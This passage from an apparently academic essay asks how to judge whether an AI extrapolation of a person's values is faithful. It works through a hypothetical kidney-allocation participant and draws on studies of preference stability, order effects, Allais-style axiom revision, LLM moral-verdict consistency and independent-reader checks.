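If Mara sees the pair ten times and chooses the patient without convictions eight times, her response stability is 0.8. On average, people gave their less common answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and most often on pairs with many trade-offs.

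This measure can look more reassuring than it should. Someone who decides by tossing a coin will score about 0.62 on average over ten repetitions, and about 0.66 over only six. Mara's 0.8 is also not her test-retest agreement, which would be only 0.68 if her answers were independent.

Repeated pairs are a small part of what people judged, so Keswani and colleagues also used the rest. They fitted a simple statistical model to a person's 60 answers in one session and another to their answers in a later session, then had both models predict choices for 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is Cohen's kappa for the two sets of predictions, which measures how much they agree beyond chance. If the models of Mara's first two sessions agree on 85% of pairs, and would agree on 50% by chance, her model stability is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70.

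A person can be stable on one measure and unstable on the other. Mara might give the same answers to all the repeated pairs because she finds them easy, while the weight she puts on a conviction falls from session to session. Her responses would then be stable but her model would not. Or she might weigh everything the same way each time but answer inconsistently because she finds the repeated pairs too close to call, so that only her model would be stable. Keswani and colleagues divided people at the median on each measure and found 147 who were stable on both, 153 unstable on both, and 104 stable on only one.

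Low model stability doesn't always mean that the person has changed, since 60 answers are not many to fit a model to. To check for this, Boerstler and colleagues applied one fixed rule to every pair each person had seen, and fitted a model to each session's results. With one of their two kinds of model, the fits from different sessions agreed on only about 88% of pairs. The fits to people's real answers agreed on about 80%, so more than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions could come from the fitting.

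They also found that models of different people agreed on about 74% of pairs, so people seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. But when they compared different people, they fitted each model to all of a person's sessions, and when they compared one person's sessions, they fitted each model to a single session. The single-session models contain more fitting error, so the comparison probably makes people look less consistent than they are.

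Instability also makes people harder to predict. In Keswani and colleagues' study, models trained on some of a person's answers mispredicted the rest about 16 percentage points more often for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an older language model, trained on everyone's answers together. Among the unstable people, models trained on a single session also tended to do worse the more questions the person had answered since, and this trend was significant for three of the four training sessions. Random variation around fixed values would produce errors but wouldn't make them more frequent over time, so some of these people may have been changing how they decided.

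### Noise or a change of mind

Keswani and colleagues think that an AI system should follow what they call legitimate changes in people's preferences, such as those that come from further thought, and ignore changes due to tiredness or inattention. But a record of choices may not show which kind of change occurred. People with stable responses relied on fewer details as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and fallen back on the details that mattered most to them, in which case their earlier answers are better evidence of their values. Or they may have been working out what they thought, which would favour their later answers.

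The formula for response stability leaves out the order of the answers, which is useful information. Below are two possible records of Mara answering the same pair twice in each of five sessions. N means she chose the patient with no convictions, and C means she chose the patient with convictions.

| Record | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | N N | C N | N N | N C | N N |
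| Late | N N | N N | N N | N N | C C |

Both records give a response stability of 0.8. The scattered one looks like occasional wavering, while the late one looks as if Mara changed her mind before the last session. If two C's fell at random among ten answers, both would land in the last session only one time in 45. That is some evidence that she changed her mind, but an investigator who checks many pairs for such patterns will find some by chance.

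A sixth and seventh session would help to settle this, because Mara should keep choosing the patient with convictions if she has changed her mind and return to her usual answer if she was tired. Showing each pair twice in a session also helps. She is unlikely to revise her values within twenty minutes, so how often she contradicts herself within a session gives an estimate of the noise. Any extra disagreement between sessions could be a real change or a mood that lasted all day. In Keswani and colleagues' data, the models of a person's sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12), which suggests some real drift, though not much over the week or two that the study lasted.

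The direction of the changes also helps distinguish noise from a change in Mara's values. Noise on close pairs should shift her answers in both directions. If she has become more lenient about crime, her answers on many pairs, including new ones, should shift in favour of patients with a criminal record, but stay the same on pairs where neither patient has one.

A control group can show how often people change their verdicts without new information about what others think. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), participants judged a real-life dilemma and said how confident they were. Some then saw how controversial the dilemma was, how certain other people were, or both, while a control group did a task without this information. Everyone then gave a final verdict. The social information can only account for changes beyond the control group's rate.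 This comparison separates noise from influence across a group, but it can't identify which individuals would have switched anyway.

Mara's reasons may be the best clue to her case. A lasting change would be explained by "I reread my statement and realised that I was punishing people" rather than "I don't remember that one". Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell why individuals change from their choices alone and need to collect their reasons too. But people's accounts of their reasons can be inaccurate even when their choices are steady. At the end of the last session, the researchers asked people how much each detail had influenced their decisions. The people with the most stable responses gave answers that differed most from the weights implied by their choices, although the result was borderline (p = 0.05). They seem to have relied on only a few details while reporting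 that more had mattered. Mara does the reverse, relying on a detail that her statement rules out.

If Mara has changed her mind, her earlier and later answers may both be accurate. An extrapolation then needs a date, because one that was faithful to her in March may no longer be faithful in June.

### Effects of order and wording

Random wavering averages out if the investigator asks often enough. But question order can push answers in one direction, and an investigator who always uses the same order will repeat that error.

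Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated actions from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In the Switch case, someone saves five people by diverting a runaway boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. In the Push case, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. Some participants saw a trapdoor version instead of Push. Switch averaged 3.2 when people saw it first and 4.2 when they had just judged one of the other cases. The share who rated Push and Switch as equally bad was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first.

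The philosophers were about as susceptible to the order effect as the other academics. So were the philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem, which suggests that a person's claim to have a stable opinion is weak evidence that they have one. Half of the participants were told to reflect and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order effect was no smaller. They still spent only a minute or two on each case, so the result is weak evidence about what a week of thought might do.

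Wording had an even larger effect. One scenario offered a choice between a programme that would save 200 of 800 people for certain and a programme with a one-in-four chance of saving them all. Across this and a similar scenario, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read how many people would die, but only 32% did when they read how many would be saved. One proposed explanation is that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the shift reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second scenario people saw, but there the answers moved towards an even split.

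Order may also influence the principles people endorse. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) reports an earlier experiment in which the order of the cases affected philosophers' endorsement of general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which treats harming someone as a means as worse than harming them as a side effect. The 2015 experiment did not reproduce the result for that doctrine, so the effect on principles is less secure than the effect on judgments about cases. It is still a reason to find out whether Mara wrote her statement before or after judging the pairs, since she might have written something different after seeing forty patients with criminal records.

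These experiments compared groups who saw different versions, so they can't show which individuals would have answered differently. An investigator can find that out for Mara by varying the order and wording between sessions. Any effect will then make her answers unstable, whereas a fixed order would hide it.

### Repeating the extrapolation

Most repetition tests of language models have looked at the models' own moral verdicts rather than extrapolations of someone's values. An extrapolator built on the same model might still change its answers for the same reasons. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had four models from 2024 and 2025 judge who was at fault. The table shows how often the verdicts changed, overall and for GPT-4.1.

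| What changed | All four models | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (three identical runs did not all agree) | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Trivial details of the story | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% | 17.2% |
| Model explained before giving a verdict | 22.8% | 21.0% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% | 39.0% |
| No instruction to give a verdict | 55.0% | 47.0% |

Trivial edits changed about as few verdicts as rerunning the models, while retelling the same dispute from a neutral first-person or third-person viewpoint changed about a quarter of them. The result in the last row is less certain, because another model had to sort free-form replies into verdicts and two human annotators agreed on only 66% of a sample.

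When each prompt was only rerun, GPT-4.1 was the steadiest of the four models. But when the researchers moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions, it changed more of its verdicts than any other model did. Four models designed to reason at length still changed 19.4% of their verdicts across different ways of asking. Current models may do better or worse than these, but rerunning the same prompt would not show which.

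Some changes to a story should affect the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sometimes added a line in which the narrator says that most people thought he had overreacted, and a reasonable judge might take that into account. Other changes are harder to classify. In one dispute, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, even though caffeine makes her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. The new line could be evidence of his attitude or only a different way to end the story. An investigator should therefore decide beforehand which changes are irrelevant.

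The same procedure would work for an extrapolation of Mara's values. The investigator would first repeat identical runs to measure the noise, then vary the wording, the point of view, the order of the steps and the model. Suppose the extrapolator returns A in 19 of 20 runs when Mara's statement comes before her choices, and B in 18 of 20 when the choices come first. Each set of runs looks stable by itself, but the extrapolator's answer on whether Mara would count a criminal record depends on the order of the source material.

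A harsher test invites the model to reach opposite conclusions. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) does this with about 115,000 pairs of prompts based on Wikipedia's accounts of controversies. One prompt might ask the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers, and the other to explain why it believes they are beneficial. Another model scores how far the two responses agree, from 0 to 100. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 and GPT-5 scored 26. Low scores may partly reflect models following instructions, since each prompt states what the model believes and asks only for an explanation.

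For Mara, the paired prompts would ask why she would count a criminal record and why she wouldn't. The extrapolator could reasonably mention the conflict in her source both times. If it instead writes a confident case for one side each time and ignores the other, neither answer is strong evidence of what she thinks.

### Why stability is not enough

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well on their test while prioritizing values that many people find undesirable. Their scoring also gives full marks to a model that refuses both prompts. An extrapolator can be just as stable without being faithful. It will give the same answer however often the investigator asks if it ignores the source and always returns the model's default view of criminal records, or if it always replies that Mara's values don't settle the matter. Trying several models may not expose this, since models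 trained on similar text can share a default.

The investigator can check by changing inputs that should affect the answer, replacing Mara's statement and choices with those of someone who says violent offenders should wait longer. If the extrapolator still returns A, its consistency has nothing to do with Mara.

People can have fixed biases too. Suppose Mara completes five sessions, each with eight new pairs of patients. In every pair, the patient who has been convicted of a violent crime is slightly sicker, and she passes over that patient in 6, 7, 6, 8 and 7 of the eight pairs. Someone with no leaning would reach at least six in every session only about once in 16,000 attempts. So noise does not explain her tendency to pass over offenders, and there is no sign that she is changing her mind. But she could produce the same record whether or not she would disown the motive behind it.

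Her statement may be equally steady. If the investigator asks her to write out her principles again after each session, she may write every time that nobody should lose a place because of how they have lived. Asking again would then confirm the evidence for both A and B.

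## The view that a faithful extrapolation is one the person accepts after hearing the reasons

An investigator could also explain the conflict to Mara by showing her how A follows from her statement and B from her choices. On the endorsement view, the faithful extrapolation is the one she accepts once she understands the reasons. If she still rejects an extrapolation after thinking it over, it isn't faithful, however well it predicts her choices.

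The argument for this view starts from Mara's authority over her own values. Other people can correct her about facts, for instance if she wrongly believes that patients with convictions do worse after a transplant, but it is much harder to see how they could correct her about what she cares about. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) distinguish between decisions that go wrong because people misunderstand their options, fail to pick the option that best serves their aims, or misjudge the aims themselves. They can define a misjudged aim precisely, but they doubt that objective evidence could ever prove that someone has misjudged their aims. If they are right, then once Mara has the facts and has reasoned carefully, nobody is better placed than she is to say how much a conviction should count.

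Her first answer need not be final, though. The best-known example of someone overruling his own first answer comes from the theory of gambling.

### Savage and Allais

The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of rational choice on a few axioms, basic rules he thought any rational person would want to follow. One was the sure-thing principle: if two options give the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. In Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais presented Savage with some hypothetical gambles, and Savage's answers violated the principle.

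Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gives the problem in dollars. The first choice is between Gamble 1, which pays $500,000 for certain, and Gamble 2, which pays $2,500,000 with a probability of 10%, $500,000 with a probability of 89%, and nothing otherwise. Most people who like certainty choose Gamble 1. The second choice is between an 11% chance of $500,000 (Gamble 3) and a 10% chance of $2,500,000 (Gamble 4). The larger prize is tempting because the chances are almost the same. Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4.

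If u is how much someone values each outcome, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.89 u($500,000) + 0.01 u($0)

and subtracting 0.89 u($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 gives the opposite inequality, once we subtract 0.89 u($0) from both sides. So no set of values can justify both choices, at least for someone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities in this way.

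Savage saw where the trouble lay when he pictured the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage takes. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Savage considered only those eleven tickets, found that he preferred the $500,000, and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had corrected an error, although he still felt drawn to his original answers.

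Allais thought that the original answers were reasonable. Gamble 1 offers a fortune with no risk, and someone might sensibly refuse to give that up for a gamble that carries a small chance of ending with nothing. Neither Gamble 3 nor Gamble 4 offers that security, so there is less reason to be cautious when choosing between them. On this view, tickets 12–100 do matter because they determine whether certainty is available, and the table that persuaded Savage leaves out the value of that certainty.

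One of Savage's judgments conflicted with his general principle, and he gave up the judgment. Someone who agreed with Allais could look at the same table and give up the principle instead. Mara could likewise change either her choices or her statement to make the two consistent.

### Reading the argument for the other side

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested in 1974 whether other people would do as Savage did. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle then read an argument for it, while those who had followed it read an argument for Allais's position, and everyone chose again. Few people changed their answers, and breaking the principle remained the most common pattern. This counts against the view that violations are mistakes people will correct once someone explains them, though the sample was small and the gambles were imaginary.

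*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) credits Humphrey and Kruse with confirming the result by modern experimental standards. One of those experiments had 147 participants, who each stood to receive real money from one of their choices. At first, 60 broke the principle and 87 followed it. After reading the argument against their own answers, 32 of the 60 switched to following it, and 33 of the 87 switched to breaking it. The number of violations therefore rose only from 60 to 61, although 65 people switched.

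The arguments did change the kind of violation. Before reading them, people who broke the principle were about as likely to do so in the direction Allais defended as in the opposite direction, for which nobody has offered much of an argument. Afterwards, 50 people broke it Allais's way and 11 the other way. The argument for the principle persuaded 53% of its readers to adopt it, while the argument for Allais persuaded 36% of its readers to adopt his pattern. If people had switched only to please the experimenter, the two rates should have been about equal, so the reasons themselves seem to have had some effect.

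Still, each person had read only the case against the choice they had just made, and nearly half of them changed it. Some would probably have changed it without reading anything, since people often choose differently when they see the same pair of kidney patients twice. For the rest, the final answer may have depended on which argument they read. If an investigator gives Mara only the case for A and she accepts it, she might have accepted an equally good case for B.

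### Choosing the rule first

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) confronted people with their own principles rather than an expert's. Their study used six axioms and 110 participants, mainly students at Ohio State University. One axiom was transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefer X to Z. Another was independence, a close relative of the sure-thing principle. It requires someone who prefers one lottery to another to keep that preference when the experimenter mixes each with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

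For each axiom, participants first decided whether to let it determine a choice for them or to make the choice themselves. They didn't know which lotteries the axiom would apply to, so handing the choice over made sense only if they trusted the axiom in general. They then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had picked because they often lead people to break the axioms. Finally, each participant saw every conflict between an axiom they had chosen and their lottery choices. They could drop the axiom, change their choices, do both or leave everything alone. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

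On average, about 85% of people chose each axiom as a rule they wanted to follow. Those who chose an axiom were no better at following it than those who didn't. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for the others, a difference that could be chance.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also included a reversed version of each axiom to check how many people would go along with any rule an experimenter showed them. One reversed rule was that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer Z to X. Only about one participant in ten chose each reversed rule. They later ran a shorter version of the study online with 500 people, using only independence and its reverse. The table shows how people dealt with the conflicts.

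| Rule the person had chosen and broken | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Independence only, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Reversed rules, laboratory | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

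The top row supports Savage. When people resolved a conflict, they usually kept the principle and corrected the judgment. But with the reversed rules, people in the laboratory were more likely to drop the rule than to change their choices.

The online results are less encouraging. People there chose reversed independence less often than independence itself (25% against 75%), but once they had chosen it, they changed their choices to fit it about as often. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that inattention and poor understanding made the online data noisier, and independence is the hardest of the six axioms to grasp. Even so, if people will revise their choices to fit a rule that makes no sense, revising them to fit a sensible rule is weak evidence that they accept the reasons for it.

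People who did better on a short test of reflective reasoning were also less inclined to side with the axiom. Those with above-average scores changed their choices to fit it in 27% of their decisions about independence and dropped it in 30%. For those with below-average scores, the figures were 36% and 17%. People who changed their choices also made their first click sooner than people who dropped the rule (28 seconds against 41). The researchers point out that a quick decision can be a sign of a strong preference. It could also mean that some people deferred to the rule without much thought. One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and switched them all, so the rule may have settled questions on which that person had no firm view.

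### Revising without a stated rule

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, let people discover an axiom's appeal without naming the axiom to them. They gave 596 Cornell students imaginary choices about investing for retirement, and presented the same choice in several forms. For example, one form might offer a 50% chance of reaching a second gamble with a 50% chance of a prize, and another the equivalent 25% chance of the prize. Students whose answers to the two forms differed later saw both on one screen, and said whether it made sense to choose the same thing in both cases or to choose differently. They could change either answer, both or neither.

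The researchers connect this procedure to reflective equilibrium and to Railton's idealised adviser. They assume that people's reconsidered choices are closer than their first choices to what those people would want if they deliberated fully and reasoned without error. The experiment can support this assumption only indirectly.

About half of the pairs that students reviewed were already consistent. These acted as a placebo, since any pressure to change an answer just because the experimenter raised it again should affect them too. The 237 students who came back for another session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs and only 1.9% of the consistent ones. Their rate of inconsistency fell from 22.4% in their first answers to 8.4% by the end of the return session. Violations of transitivity fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%.

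The placebo rules out the idea that students changed answers whenever they saw them again. It doesn't rule out that they guessed the researchers wanted consistency, because students who guessed this would have had no reason to change a consistent pair. But one kind of inconsistency was as common at the end as at the beginning. Some students chose differently when the screen showed, in grey, what could have happened earlier but hadn't, although according to the axiom those lost possibilities should make no difference. Benjamin and colleagues connect this exception to regret. If students had changed their answers just to please the researchers, they should have removed this inconsistency too.

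### Why the experiments disagree

Herweg and colleagues thought that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the axioms, so they changed it for their own experiment in Bonn, which had 237 participants and tested four axioms. They left out reversed rules, since these might make ordinary axioms look good by comparison. They called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a decision rule. At the revision stage, participants saw all their choices relating to an axiom together, whether or not they had broken it.

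The new design also gave people a reason to break the axioms. One pair of lotteries paid as follows:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but Lottery 1 gives a 62% chance of at least €9 and Lottery 2 only 58%. Under the axiom of stochastic dominance, everyone should choose Lottery 1, because its chance of paying at least a given amount is never lower and sometimes higher. But someone who chooses it may end up in the last column, with nothing, knowing that Lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might knowingly choose Lottery 2.

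Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Of the 240 cases that fit one of these definitions, 70% were intentional. By contrast, Nielsen and Rehbeck had found that people who made their rules and choices consistent with each other sided with the axiom 79% of the time.

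Much of the disagreement comes from which people the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people to reconsider a violation only if they had already chosen the axiom, so their figures left out people who rejected the axiom, broke it and would have kept breaking it. When Herweg and colleagues also left such people out, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom.

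| Axiom | Intentional, everyone | Intentional, only people who first chose the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency (same choice when the odds are the same) | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence (ignore an outcome that both options share) | 91% | 63% |

Even with this restriction, stochastic dominance was the only axiom that people broke significantly more often by mistake than on purpose. For the other three, the difference could be due to chance, so the choice of whom to count probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. The format of the lotteries doesn't seem to be the main reason. When another 112 people saw the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plain format, which doesn't show which outcomes coincide, the share of intentional violations stayed high for the three axioms that allowed a comparison. Herweg and colleagues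 did not test their other changes one at a time, so the missing reversed rules, the softer label, the grouped revisions and the choice of lotteries could each have contributed.

About half of the participants broke stochastic dominance at least once in the fuller formats, but nobody did in the plain one, where it was easy to see that one lottery was better. The plain format also hides the possible regret. So perhaps people in the fuller formats broke the axiom for a reason they accepted, namely avoiding regret, or perhaps they never noticed that their lottery had worse odds. Asking them whether they stand by the choice cannot separate these explanations unless someone first checks that they have seen both the worse odds and the possible regret.

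People who change nothing are also hard to interpret. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, the original answers stood unless someone altered them. People left 40% of the conflicts they saw last unresolved, compared with 31% of those they saw first, a difference that could be chance. In another version, where people faced more conflicts and had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves, the share rose from 33% of the first conflicts to 65% of the last, which does suggest fatigue. Herweg and colleagues count some inaction as intentional, as when someone rejects an axiom at the start, breaks it and then leaves everything alone. That may be a considered refusal, but a tired participant's answers would look the same.

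### Confirming a statement of one's values

Anyone can check whether a choice breaks an axiom. Moral principles are rarely that exact, and Mara's clause about how people have lived leaves room to argue about what it covers. So before asking whether she accepts what her principle implies, we need to know whether its wording expresses what she values.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built a procedure for this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about what mattered to them in such a case and wrote a short statement of the value behind their answer. The participant could correct the statement before confirming it. Participants also read about people who had moved from one value to another and said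 whether the change had made them wiser. At the end, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well.

Letting people correct the draft is an advantage over a questionnaire with fixed options, and a statement they have confirmed is a better source. But it still needs extrapolating. Mara could sincerely confirm a statement that nobody should lose a place because of how they have lived, without her or the interviewer noticing that it conflicts with her choices. An endorsement test has to show her at least one case where the statement implies something she might reject. The high approval rate is also for the process as a whole, and doesn't show how many people would have approved an equally well-written statement of someone else's values.

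The questions about becoming wiser come closer to what an extrapolator needs, because they concern where reflection should lead. But people answering them are judging a change in somebody else. Mara may think that a stranger became wiser by no longer holding patients' crimes against them, and still feel no inclination to do the same.

### Putting the conflict to Mara

The investigator could begin with the eight pairs in which the patient with a violent conviction was slightly sicker. Mara passed over that patient in six of them. She should see all eight together, since she could explain away any single choice as a close call. The investigator should mix in pairs that don't conflict with her statement, to learn how often she changes an answer just because she sees it again.

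Next she needs to hear the reasons for both sides, at similar length. The reason for A is that her statement makes no exception for crime. The reason for B is that she may have been thinking only of damage to one's own health when she wrote it. She should explain each argument in her own words before she decides. Nielsen and Rehbeck admit that they could not reliably tell people who rejected a rule from people who had failed to understand it.

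The form should have no option preselected and should require her to pick one: change some or all of her choices, rewrite her statement, do both, or change neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck required their online participants to answer actively in this way, so that nobody could leave a conflict in place without choosing to. An investigator who asks only "Do you accept A?" treats her statement as fixed and her choices as what needs correcting.

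Bernheim and colleagues, whose experiments covered more than 74,000 decisions, found that people who report low confidence in a choice often don't think they chose badly. Some are nearly indifferent between the options, some only fear that a good choice will turn out badly, and others see more than one defensible way to decide. If the investigator also asks Mara how confident she is and she says only 60%, the investigator should ask why.

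If Mara accepts A and changes the six choices, she is treating them as Savage treated his choice of Gamble 4, as errors by a standard she already held. That is good evidence that A is faithful to her reflective judgments, but much weaker evidence of what she will do next week. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people who wanted a rule broke it as often as people who didn't, and Herweg and colleagues found the same (41% and 39%). Mara may sincerely accept A and still pass over the next violent offender, in which case B would still be the better forecast of her vote.

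She might instead keep her choices and rewrite the statement to say that nobody should lose a place because of what they have done to their own health. A still follows from her original wording, but she has now rejected it as an account of what she thinks. The new wording is consistent with B but does not imply it, so the investigator should ask separately whether she accepts that a record should count somewhat.

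A rewritten principle could express what she meant all along, or she could have made it up on the spot to excuse her choices. One way to find out is to ask her about cases that played no part in the rewriting. If harm to others is what matters to her, she should also hold it against a patient that he injured someone while driving drunk, even if he was never convicted, and she should care less about a conviction for possessing drugs. If she accepts these consequences, the new principle explains more than the choices it was written to fit. But if she keeps adding exceptions until it fits only her eight answers, the principle is just a list of those answers.

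If Mara keeps both the statement and the choices, she may still have thought it through. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that a good general rule can conflict with a good judgment about one case, and that people may side with the rule on some occasions and the case on others without abandoning either. Mara might believe that hospitals should ignore how people have lived, but also that she could not bring herself to pass over a victim in favour of an attacker. An extrapolator should then report the conflict, since neither A nor B alone would describe her view. Fatigue could produce the same answer, so it is worth asking her again another day.

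A rejection can mislead too. Mara may reject B because she dislikes how it makes her look, then accept it a month later when nobody is watching. She would also find the extrapolations that Yudkowsky placed at a long distance incomprehensible as she is now, so her accepting or rejecting them wouldn't tell us much, and the test works best for conclusions she can follow in an afternoon.

The test also changes the person who takes it. Once Mara has read the arguments and rewritten her statement, she has already resolved the conflict, so an extrapolator that starts from the new version has an easier task. Investigators should therefore record A and B, with their reasons, before she sees either, and ask her about those versions. If someone adjusts an extrapolation during the conversation until she agrees, her agreement may reflect persuasion as much as her values.

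## The view that a faithful extrapolation is one independent readers find in the source

On this view, an extrapolation is faithful if independent readers, who didn't produce it and aren't its subject, find that it follows from the source. If someone adjusts an extrapolation until Mara agrees with it, it may end up having little in common with what she wrote. A reader who compares the two can notice this, even if the conversation has persuaded Mara.

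Readers need only the text. An executor can't ask a dead woman what she meant by a vague clause in her will, but any number of people can read the will. If an investigator suspects that the first readers were careless, others can repeat the work, but Mara can hear the arguments for the first time only once. Outside readers also have less reason than Mara to prefer an extrapolation that flatters her. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) adapted AI advice to people's values. They avoided measuring success by asking users whether the advice reflected their values, because the answers would also depend on other qualities of the advice.

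Readers can also check an extrapolation step by step. Mara wrote that nobody should lose a place because of how they have lived. A crime is part of how someone has lived, so nobody should lose a place because of a crime, and so a criminal record should not count. Mara could accept that conclusion without noticing that the last step goes further than the one before it. If two patients have equal need and the hospital uses a clean record only to break the tie, it isn't obvious that the other patient has "lost a place". A reader who has to justify each step is more likely to catch this.

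### Checking one claim at a time

The investigator first splits the extrapolation into claims that can be right or wrong separately. "Mara would ignore criminal records because she distrusts punishment" contains one claim about records and another about her motive. A reader might find the first in her statement but not the second, and a single verdict on the whole sentence would hide that.

Readers then give each claim one of three verdicts. A claim is implied if anyone who accepts the statement must also accept the claim. It is compatible but added if it is consistent with the statement but does not follow from it, and contradicted if nobody could consistently hold both. For "implied" and "contradicted", readers must cite the passage that settles the matter. Here is how readers might judge four claims against Mara's statement.

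| Claim about Mara's values | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers should not lose a place for smoking | Implied | Smoking is part of "how they have lived" |
| Between equally sick patients, the younger should go first | Compatible but added | She says nothing about age |
| Heavy drinkers should give up their place to others | Contradicted | Drinking is part of "how they have lived" |
| Violent offenders should not lose a place for their crimes | Implied, or compatible but added | Depends on whether "how they have lived" covers crime |

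The middle verdict matters because compatibility is easy to achieve. Her statement is equally compatible with putting younger or older patients first. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, found the same problem when they checked AI responses against OpenAI's model specification, which sets out how the company's models should behave. In one case, a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing. Every response passed the check because the specification had no guidance on which kind of refusal was better.

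Readers shouldn't know who or what produced the extrapolation, or which verdict the investigator hopes for. Someone other than the extrapolator should shuffle all the claims and rewrite them in the same plain style, so that the quality of the prose doesn't sway readers. If the question is what Mara's statement implies, readers shouldn't see her choices either, since knowing that she passes over violent offenders could affect how they read her words.

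The investigator should also mix in decoys, which are claims from an extrapolation of somebody else's statement about kidneys. If readers mark 70% of Mara's claims as implied and only 10% of the decoys, they are probably responding to her text. If they mark 60% of the decoys as implied, they are probably approving anything that sounds reasonable. Because people share many values, some decoys may also follow from Mara's statement, and the investigator should remove those before the test starts.

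Poole and Jahanbakhsh's data suggest that readers find values in a text that have little to do with it. People rated how strongly AI-written advice expressed particular values, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (strongly). Ratings still averaged 3.2 for values that the researchers' classifier had labeled irrelevant to the situation. The classifier may have missed some relevant values, but a rating of 3 evidently doesn't mean much without something to compare it with.

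### How far two readers agree

Suppose two readers assess 100 claims, and we count "implied" as accepting a claim and the other two verdicts as rejecting it.

| | Second reader accepts | Second reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First reader accepts** | 60 | 10 |
| **First reader rejects** | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 claims, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each accepts 70% of the claims, so chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, and Cohen's kappa is

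κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The same 80% agreement can mean much less. Suppose the extrapolator pads the list with claims that barely reword the statement. The readers both accept 80 claims, never both reject one, and disagree on the other 20, with each accepting 10 of them. Each now accepts 90%, so chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is about −0.11. The readers may be just as careful as before, but they have little opportunity to show it when almost every claim is acceptable. Decoys and contradicted claims help with this too, because they give readers something to reject.

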